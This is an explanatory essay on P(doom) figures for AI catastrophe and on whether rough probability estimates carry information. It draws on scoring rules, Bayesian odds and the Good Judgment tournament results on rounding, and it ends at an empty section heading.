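# Whether rough probability estimates carry real information: forecasting tournaments and AI doom figures

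## Rough AI-risk figures and what they might tell us

P(doom) is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) for how likely someone thinks an event is, whether or not there are past cases to count. For example, a doctor might give a patient with a never-before-seen illness a 20% chance of recovery.

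AI researchers shared such figures for years before the public took much notice. That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took this as an expert's warning, while others objected that he had made the number up, and much of the argument since then has been about the number itself.

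### The figures in use

The best-documented recent set of figures comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction-level risks. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is well above the median.

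The 25% covers extinction or "disempowerment" from any cause, including nuclear war or a pandemic, so it is easy to misquote as the chance that AI kills everyone. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans permanently lose power. Another would not count a future in which human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on events. The sample matters too, because most people who attend such a meeting have already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. Larger exercises, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and surveys of AI researchers, produced lower medians.

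Figures from individuals vary even more in what they refer to. Hubinger's is among the clearest. The economics writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as believing AI could kill all humans and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade", or by about 2036. Even so, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post accurately but a few lines later describes it as a forecast for 2030. Someone who gives 10% to a ten-year period would normally give less to its first four years.

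Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much vaguer figure in September 2025. Asked for his P(doom), he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not say by when, or what would count as "badly". The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably expressing a general outlook more than dividing up the possibilities.

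Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern neural networks, has given the most-quoted range, 10% to 20%. Fortune reported that in April 2025 he applied it to AI systems taking over and called it a "wild guess". By autumn 2026 journalists were attaching the same range to other events. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. These are different events, and their probabilities need not be close. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of Hinton's BBC interview in September 2026, he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. If the probability stays at 10% while the period shrinks, the risk per year rises.

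The most extreme figures come from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying expert prediction. Its AI forecasters also give low figures, putting the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

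Some of this spread is disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. A person could consistently give under 0.5% for the next four years and 10% for the next forty. But Yampolskiy and Huang would disagree under almost any shared definition.

### Whether the number adds anything

Sceptics object to what listeners assume when they hear a probability. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading AI company take it for an expert estimate. Expert estimates normally draw on evidence. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks for comparison and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold does not object to public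 warnings or to explaining how things could go wrong, but he thinks the number makes the claim seem more authoritative than the reasoning behind it justifies. Huang made the same complaint more bluntly when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science".

Tetlock's method for testing forecasters, as Harford summarizes it, was to tie a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This does not help much with forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true, and survival past the deadline would be little evidence against a forecaster who said 10%, since that forecast already implied a 90% chance of survival. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Hinton concedes much of this. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone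 who estimates these probabilities is giving a gut feeling.

Rough figures are worth keeping because the alternative is a word, and the available words are very loose. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind described the odds of AI wiping out humanity as "not zero", which is true of both a one-in-a-billion chance and a 60% chance. Tetlock complained that this kind of vagueness kept pundits from being held to account. Giving a number at least commits the speaker to something and rules out other possibilities. In the BBC interview Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In the Chinese account, he also dismissed 1% as silly. These remarks are consistent, because a person may have no way to choose between 8% and 25% and still be confident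 that one in a thousand is far too low. A rough figure conveys that confidence, while a phrase like "not zero" does not.

Gold grants part of this, since he accepts that putting probabilities on beliefs can help people compare them and revise them as new information arrives. His main disagreement with Hinton is over whether the guesser knows anything worth recording. If Hinton's sense that 1% is too low comes from decades of watching neural networks exceed expectations, a rough figure preserves some of that experience, but it could instead reflect only alarm or hearing colleagues repeat 10%. Neither side can settle this by inspecting the number. One partial way forward is to ask forecasters about smaller harms that people can observe and count. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook does this, with questions that start at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford thinks we might well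 learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. That is uncertain, because a system that causes a costly accident may fail quite differently from one that kills a tenth of humanity.

The sceptics' argument also applies to low numbers. Dina points out that Huang was making a claim about evidence when he called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science, whereas 0% is a claim about probability. If the evidence cannot support 10%, it is hard to see how it could support exactly zero. Perhaps Huang meant "too small to bother with" and rounded down. The AI forecasters' figure of under 0.5% by 2030 would also round to 0% at the nearest whole per cent.

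### Belief, accuracy and choice

A rough number can carry information in three senses, and people who argue about P(doom) often switch between them. The number may reflect what the speaker believes, it may track what happens in the world, or it may affect what someone decides.

A nervous traveller might stay at home because she sincerely thinks her flight has a 30% chance of crashing. The figure honestly reports her belief and changes her choice, but it is far too high as an estimate of the risk. Harford describes planners at a large mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but it would still have been little use to them, because they needed to know whether the demand would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He also retells the story of Louis XI's astrologer, whom the king had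 decided to execute. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. This answer saved his life, though he had no need to believe it and nothing suggests it was accurate.

P(doom) figures can fail even the test that sounds easiest of these, reporting a belief. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% P(doom) can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If the speaker means "I cannot rule this out and it frightens me" and the listener hears a measured failure rate, the listener has not learned what the speaker believes.

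Forecasters distinguish calibration from discrimination when they assess how well probabilities track the world. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 of every 100 days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so his forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Both terms describe sets of forecasts, so a single P(doom) has neither property. At most, one can check how the same person or method has done on other questions.

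Hinton defended his figure almost entirely as a practical guide to choices. In Constantin's account, he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. A very rough number can be enough here, because a 5% or 20% chance would keep most people off the bus too. But the comparison assumes that the 10% is roughly right, which is the point in dispute, and that people lose little by staying off. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a more personal version. He had put off reading about the subject partly because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making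 a big effort to reduce it.

In the same essay, Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, that figure is a thousandth of the world's population, and it is the same whether the risk started at 1%, 10% or 50%. The result depends on how much the work reduces the risk, which a P(doom) doesn't measure.

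### How far apart the numbers are, and how firm

How far apart 1%, 10% and 50% are depends on the scale. In percentage points, the step from 1% to 10% is small (9 points) and the step from 10% to 50% is large (40 points). As ratios, the first step is larger, because 10% is ten times 1%, a full order of magnitude, while 50% is only five times 10%. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. They are 1 to 99 at 1%, 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so the first step multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 9. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds to turn equal multiplications into equal distances, the two steps are about equally long. Someone who thinks in percentage points will tend to treat 1% and 10% as close, unlike someone who thinks in odds.

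A bin is a range of probabilities that a person treats as one value. Someone who sorts every risk into "low", "medium" and "high" uses three bins, and a forecaster who only gives multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, uses eleven. Estimates that fall into few bins are coarse. Coarseness is a property of the scale, separate from how likely the person is to change an estimate and how good the estimate is.

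The blogger Liam Robins's estimates show that a precise figure can be unstable. In August 2026 he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), a little over a year after an essay in which he gave 3.38%. His odds had risen roughly sixfold. He explained the change, and it is sensible to revise a belief when the evidence shifts, but the size of the move means that the first figure was uncertain, in that more evidence or thought could easily shift it. Giving the figure to two decimal places did not convey that uncertainty. Hinton's range is coarser but has been fairly stable, at 10% to 20% in both April 2025 and October 2026.

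The figure's decimals and stability have no bearing on whether it is wrong. A probability is wrong when it fits the evidence badly, or when events given that probability happen much more or much less often than it implies, and a person can hold a wrong number for years. A single outcome seldom exposes the error, because it can refute outright only estimates of 0% or 100%. If AI has killed nobody by 2036, that will refute neither Hubinger's "more than 10%" nor an estimate of one in a million. Rounding Robins's 17.42% to 20% would make it coarser, but it would be just as open to revision and almost as right or wrong as before.

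## What rounding a probability loses, in theory

A forecaster who believes an event has a 37% chance and says "40%" loses some information. We can measure the loss by scoring the stated probability against what happens and averaging the score over the possible outcomes. The two scores forecasters use most, the Brier score and the log score, treat small probabilities very differently, which matters because many P(doom) figures are small.

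### Scoring a stated probability

Let q be the stated probability, and let x equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − x)², averaged over all of a forecaster's questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Some writers also add the squared error on the event not happening, which doubles every figure.)

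The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of q scores log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A forecast of 40% scores −1.32 bits if the event happens and −0.74 if it doesn't. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments that his mathematics department at York runs. After the department switched to log scores, some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished on minus infinity.

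Now suppose the true probability is p. The event happens with probability p and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, so the expected Brier score for saying q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This simplifies to

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The p(1 − p) term comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can avoid it. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for saying q instead of p. It is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by stating anything other than what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, contrasts such scores with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties without predicting any better.

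The same subtraction for the log score gives an expected cost of

p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Tammet, Järv and Draheim explain this quantity through betting in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). A gambler splits all her money between an event and its opposite, at even odds, in proportion to her probabilities. If she has £100 and says 80%, she stakes £80 and £20, and ends the round with £160 or £40. Over many rounds her money grows fastest if her probabilities are the true ones. If they aren't, the formula gives the shortfall in growth per round. Even a shortfall of 0.01 bits per round leaves her, after 100 rounds, with about half of what she would have had with accurate probabilities.

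The table applies both formulas to some typical errors. The last column gives the number of such bets after which the gambler would have about half the money she could have had.

| True probability | Stated as | Brier cost | Log cost (bits) | Bets to fall to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | 0.0009 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 | 2 |
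| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0097 | 100 |

Rounding 37% to 40% loses almost nothing by either measure. The unavoidable part of the Brier score at 37% is 0.23, about 260 times the amount the rounding adds.

These losses are calculated as if the unrounded figure were the true probability, but a real forecaster's unrounded figure is off too. If her forecasts are calibrated, the loss from rounding adds to the loss from her own error under the Brier score. Suppose her figures typically miss the true probability by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to her score per question. Rounding them to the nearest 10% adds about 0.0008 more on average, so her forecasts get slightly worse. Rounding can help someone whose forecasts are too extreme, because coarse categories pull 2% and 98% back towards the middle. Finding out how often that happens with real forecasters takes tournament data.

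### Errors among small probabilities

The Brier penalty for misstating a probability depends only on the distance in percentage points between the stated and true probabilities. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% has overstated the risk tenfold, but the penalty is only 0.00008. Someone who says 46% when the truth is 37% gets a penalty 100 times as large for an error that most people would consider minor.

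The Brier score can produce odd rankings. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten and compares a forecaster who always says 0% with one who always says 25%. The 0% forecaster gets the better Brier score because she is off by ten percentage points and the other by fifteen, even though she has called a regularly occurring event impossible. Jewson thinks this is reason enough to replace the Brier score with one based on the likelihood of the observed outcomes, which amounts to the log score.

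Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, found the same problem in a field where the true probabilities are tiny. They used 0.1% as their example because it was comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck the city. They show that, at any true probability below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true value. They suggest that the log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence could put lives at risk, and that the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous.

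MacKay compares how the Brier and log scores penalize small errors. Under both, the penalty is about half the squared error times a factor, which is always 2 for the Brier score. For the log score (with natural logarithms) the factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a true probability of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%. The log score therefore penalizes a tiny error of a given size in percentage points about 25 times as heavily at 1% as at 50%.

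*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as an average over people who each act once the forecast probability passes their own threshold. If the truth is 1% and the forecaster says 10%, only people whose thresholds lie between the two choose wrongly. The Brier score spreads thresholds evenly from 0% to 100%, so those people are only 9% of the total. The log score spreads them evenly along the log-odds scale, which gives the range from 1% to 10% about as much weight as the range from 10% to 50%. Many people would want to act on a risk like human extinction at a probability of a few per cent or less, so the log score's weighting seems more relevant there. Someone who already knows their own threshold doesn't need either score and can check whether the forecast is above or below it.

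The log score also penalizes a forecaster more for understating a small probability than for overstating it by the same number of points. If the true probability is 10%, a forecaster who says 1% loses an average of 0.21 bits compared with saying 10%, while one who says 19% loses 0.04. The forecaster who says 1% gains about 0.14 bits in each of the nine cases out of ten where the event doesn't happen, but she loses 3.3 bits in the tenth, more than she gained in the other nine combined.

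Low P(doom) figures are not always the riskier ones to give. When two estimates are wrong by the same factor, the one that is too high has the larger expected loss. If the true probability is 10%, the expected loss is 0.53 bits for saying 50% (five times too high) and 0.12 bits for saying 2% (five times too low). A forecaster has to go as low as about 0.1% to lose as much as by saying 50%. Below that the loss grows without limit, and an estimate of 0%, like the one Jensen Huang gave for AI ending the world by 2030, has an infinite expected loss if the true probability is above zero.

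### The evidence between 1%, 10% and 50%

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so that 1%, 10% and 50% become 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses the example of working out whether Betty or Andrew is the driver at an airport pick-up. The odds start at 1:1. The car is blue, which is half as likely with Betty as with Andrew. The driver honks, which is four times as likely with Betty, and the car arrived early, which is twice as likely with her. Multiplying gives 4:1, or an 80% chance that the driver is Betty. In base-2 logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, in which the blue car counts for −1 bit, the honk for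 2 and the early arrival for 1.

By the same rule, going from 1% to 10% takes evidence 11 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and going from 10% to 50% takes evidence 9 times as likely. A medical test that comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it has a likelihood ratio of 9. One positive result takes a patient from 10% to 50%. A patient who starts at 1% reaches only about 8%, and a second, independent positive result brings that to 45%. So if two people started with the same estimate and now say 1% and 50%, explaining the gap takes evidence roughly as strong as two positive results on such a test. Going from 37% to 40% takes evidence only 1.14 times as likely, about as much as a vague rumour might supply.

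This is the main reason that rounding 12% to 10% is so different from rounding 1% to 10%. But a figure doesn't show how the speaker reached it. Two people may have seen the same evidence but started from different odds. Nobody has run anything like a medical test for AI catastrophe, so much of the gap between P(doom) figures may come from those starting odds.

A speaker may also have counted the same evidence more than once. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying the odds from two people's reports is correct only if both started from the same prior probability and their evidence is independent. Someone who hears three colleagues give high figures based on the same argument should change their estimate less than if each colleague had a separate argument.

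### What each digit is worth

Lewis (2020) argued in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasters should state their best guess unrounded, even when they are very unsure of it, and say separately how much they expect it to change with further thought. One of his reasons was that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% loses half the information. This puzzled a commenter. It seemed to her that if she had no idea what Lewis thought, learning that his figure was roughly 20% would give her most of what she would get from learning that it was 23%.

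Both were right, because they meant different things by information. Picking out one of 100 equally likely percentages takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and picking out one of ten takes about 3.3, so the two digits of "23" take the same number of bits to transmit. But the tens digit is more useful. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker's figure is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 99. If she guesses the middle of the range, her average squared error is 0.083. Once she hears the tens digit and guesses the middle of that group of ten, it falls to 0.0008. The tens digit removes 99% of the error, leaving only 1% for the units digit to remove. Lewis accepted that the tens digit is worth more and described the pattern as diminishing returns to information.

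The pattern doesn't hold near zero. The tens digit of both 1% and 9% is 0, so a listener who hears only that digit can't tell odds of 1:99 from odds of about 1:10. For small probabilities, the first nonzero digit and its position matter most, so "about 1%" is much more informative than "under 10%".

Rounding also matters when a decision depends on a small difference. Lewis's example is someone assessing famine prevention in South Sudan, who thinks there is a 12% chance of famine if nothing is done. Rounding that to 10% makes the estimated benefit a sixth smaller, and the error carries through every later calculation. Lewis argues that if a recommendation depends on whether a rough guess is 10% or 12%, that is a reason to study the guess further rather than dismiss the recommendation, and that if there is no time for more study, the unrounded figure is still slightly better to act on. This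 seems right, but it applies to few uses of P(doom), because hardly anyone who has to choose what to do about AI would choose differently at 12% than at 10%.

### Measuring how precise forecasts are

In principle, one could measure how precise a forecaster's probabilities are by making them gradually coarser until her scores get worse. The obvious way to do this is to round them, but *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023), identifies two problems with rounding. First, it can improve a forecast by luck. If a forecaster says 75% and the event happens, rounding to 77% improves her score. Second, very heavy rounding turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the scores of anyone who was doing worse than chance.

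niplav's alternative is to add random noise. The procedure takes a set of forecasts on questions that have already resolved, converts each probability to log-odds, adds a random amount within a fixed width, converts the result back to a probability and computes the average log score. It repeats this many times to average out the luck, then widens the noise until the score has dropped by 0.01. A set of forecasts that can absorb only a little noise before this happens counts as more precise.

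The noise goes into the log-odds because equal steps in percentage points are not equal changes of opinion. A post on simulated forecasters, *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, adds noise the same way. In its example, going from 50% to 55% only changes the odds from 1:1 to 11:9, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from 189:11 to 199:1.

niplav ran the method on four collections of forecasts. The widths at which the score had dropped by 0.01 were:

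| Forecasts | Noise width |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, surveys | 1.50 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook | 1.32 |
| Metaculus | 1.19 |

The Good Judgment Project was a large forecasting tournament, and Metaculus and PredictionBook are websites where people record predictions. niplav gives the widths in bits, but the post's worked example uses natural logarithms, so each unit is larger than a bit. A width of 1.50 turns a 10% forecast into a range of 5% to 19%, and a width of 1.19 turns it into a range of 6% to 17%. If the method works, forecasters on these platforms could have blurred their figures by that much with little loss of accuracy.

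The most damaging objection may be a commenter's question about how the results would differ for forecasts that were perfectly calibrated to any number of decimal places. For small amounts of noise, the expected drop in the log score is about half of p(1 − p) times the variance of the noise. A perfect forecaster would lose 0.01 at a width of about 1.0 if every question were a coin flip, and at about 1.6 if every event had a 10% chance. All four of niplav's results lie between those values. The differences between platforms could therefore reflect how far their questions' probabilities were from 50%, and have little to do with the skill or precision of the forecasters.

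The cut-off of 0.01 is also arbitrary, as niplav acknowledges, and another commenter thought the method should have users state how much loss they will accept. The critic who asked about perfect forecasts also doubted that precision is a fixed property of a forecaster, since the measured precision depends on the scoring rule. Adding noise can improve the Brier score of forecasts that are worse than chance, and one of niplav's complaints about rounding was that it can do the same.

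The objection that applies most directly to P(doom) came from a commenter who imagined two people estimating the chance of drawing a red marble from an urn. Alice says 32.69230769% because she watched 52 marbles go in, 17 of them red. Bob gives the same figure because he felt like it. Only Alice's decimals mean something, but the two forecasters' records will be identical whatever colour is drawn, so no method that looks only at forecasts and outcomes can tell them apart. Such a method could distinguish them over hundreds of draws from different urns, because only Alice's figures would follow the urns' contents. For a single forecast about an event that happens at most once, we can distinguish them only by asking how they got the number.

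## What rounding did to accuracy in the Good Judgment tournaments

Only a long record on many questions can separate someone like Alice, who counted the marbles, from someone like Bob. The Good Judgment Project built such records between 2011 and 2015, as one of five university teams in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It won every tournament by a wide margin, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Its volunteers gave percentages on questions such as who would become president of Russia, or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

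In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used these forecasts to measure how much accuracy people lose by rounding, with intelligence analysts in mind. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Many analysts still defend such wording by arguing that world politics is too complex for numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", since the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. Hinton's critics make a similar complaint about his 10%.

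### The rounding test

The study covers 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions by 1,832 people who each made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams and given a random subset about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

Friedman and colleagues first scored the original forecasts using the Brier score. They then rounded the forecasts by dividing the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, any forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They rounded forecasts on a boundary, such as 50% with two bins, up or down at random. They chose the numbers of bins to match the ways analysts write. Two bins match a phrase like "we judge", which means only that a claim is probably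 true. Three match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven match the official scale of probability words, from "remote" to "almost certain".

Finally, they scored the rounded forecasts and calculated the percentage by which the score had worsened. If a group's average Brier score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error was 25%.

The researchers measured the loss from rounding question by question, averaging a group's scores on each question and counting the question once. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and people revise their own, so the 888,328 forecasts contain far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Averaging cuts the sample to 380, which makes it harder for a small loss to reach statistical significance. When the researchers treated each forecast separately, they got losses of about the same size. Their findings also held when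 they replaced forecasts with the average forecast in the bin, which is fairer than the midpoint where answers cluster at one end.

### Losses with two, three and seven bins

The table gives each group's mean rounding error, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
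| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding made every group less accurate, though with seven bins the loss was tiny for most people. Across all forecasters, the mean loss of 1.9% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the median loss of 1.2% is. Losses were larger with fewer bins and for better forecasters. People with both training and teammates lost several times as much accuracy as people with neither, presumably because their forecasts contained more useful fine distinctions.

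The 562% for superforecasters is an average of the percentages by which their score worsened on each question, and these are enormous wherever the starting score was close to zero. Their average score of 0.093 can't have risen by 562%, because that would take it to 0.62. Two bins turn every forecast into 25% or 75%, so the worst possible Brier score after rounding is 0.5625. If a group gives a 5% chance to something that doesn't happen, its score is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 2,400% worse but still good. Superforecasters often started with scores near zero, scoring 0.032 or better on half the questions. The median is therefore a better guide to what rounding did on a typical question.

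The median losses from rounding are still meaningful. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project's training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Very roughly, then, rounding a superforecaster's estimates to seven bins loses as much accuracy on a typical question as the training gives a newcomer. For forecasters in general, the loss is a small fraction of that.

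The journal article gives the superforecasters' mean loss with seven bins as 40.4%, but the 2019 chapter by the same five researchers gives it as 10.4%. The other numbers that appear in both tables agree, so 10.4% is probably a misprint.

Real words would probably reduce accuracy more than this simulated rounding, because the test assumes readers know where each bin begins and ends. A US intelligence report of 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on it, then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, according to a passage that Econlib quotes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

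### When 1% and 10% share a bin

Seven equal bins group all forecasts from 0% to 14% together, so 1% and 10% both become 7%. Of the seven bins, this one matters most for P(doom). Friedman and colleagues calculated rounding errors separately for each bin, under both the Brier score and the log score. The table gives means, with medians in brackets. A minus sign means that rounding improved the score.

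| Original forecast | Ordinary forecasters, Brier | Ordinary forecasters, log | Superforecasters, Brier | Superforecasters, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |
| 15–28% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 3.5% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) | 9.9% (9.4%) |
| 29–42% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 4.4% (3.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 0.9% (0.8%) | 1.8% (1.0%) | 1.2% (0.7%) |

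The bins above 56% have the same figures in reverse order, because a 97% chance that something happens is also a 3% chance that it doesn't. The lowest bin therefore includes people who were nearly sure that an event would happen as well as people who were nearly sure that it wouldn't. (The article's table labels the ordinary forecasters "all forecasters" while its text calls them nonsuperforecasters, so their columns may include the superforecasters too.)

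Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy by far the most in the lowest-probability bin, where it worsened their Brier scores by 85.8% on average and 32.2% at the median. For forecasts near 50%, it worsened them by 2% or less. The pattern was similar for log scores, though the mean loss of 70.4% was not statistically significant.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 1%, rounding it to about 7% makes her expected Brier score about 38% worse. If she says 10%, rounding to the same figure makes it less than 1% worse. Nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from forecasts of 1%, which rounding multiplies by about seven.

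The researchers also tested the scale that the US Director of National Intelligence adopted in 2015, which has seven categories of unequal width. Its lowest category, "remote", covers only 1% to 5%, so 1% and 10% fall into different bins. Rounding to this scale worsened superforecasters' scores by 6.1% on average and 1.7% at the median, compared with 40.4% and 10.2% for seven equal bins. Both scales have seven categories, and the Director's are wider towards the middle, so the improvement must come from the narrow categories at the two ends. For forecasters this accurate, one extra cut near 5% avoids most of the loss from the coarse scale.

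These results don't isolate the difference between 1% and 10%. The lowest bin also contains forecasts of 0%, and 19% of all forecasts in the study were exactly 0% or 100%. Much of the loss may come from questions whose answers were nearly certain, where superforecasters said 0% or 1% and 7% was clearly too high.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether easy forecasts explained the loss of accuracy from rounding. They set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, made within two weeks of a question's closing. They split the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead people were forecasting, and rounding generally reduced accuracy in all three. Lay-ups therefore don't explain the loss across the scale as a whole, but Friedman and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the lowest bin.

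Rounding did not consistently hurt ordinary forecasters. It made their mean Brier score in the lowest bin 3.4% worse but improved the median by 0.5%, and under the log score it helped them at both the mean and the median. On a typical question, replacing every figure from 0% to 14% with 7% would have slightly improved their score.

The likely reason is overconfidence. Changing 1% to 7% improves the expected Brier score whenever such events happen more than about 4% of the time, because their actual frequency is then closer to 7% than to 1%. The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily, so rounding helps more under it. A single wrong forecast of 0% would give a group an infinitely bad log score, so the researchers changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before scoring. A lower floor, such as 0.1%, would probably have made rounding look even better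 for ordinary forecasters.

Hearing "1%" instead of "somewhere under 14%" was very useful when the forecast came from a superforecaster, but a listener who took an ordinary volunteer's figure at face value usually gained nothing from the extra precision.

### How many bins people could use

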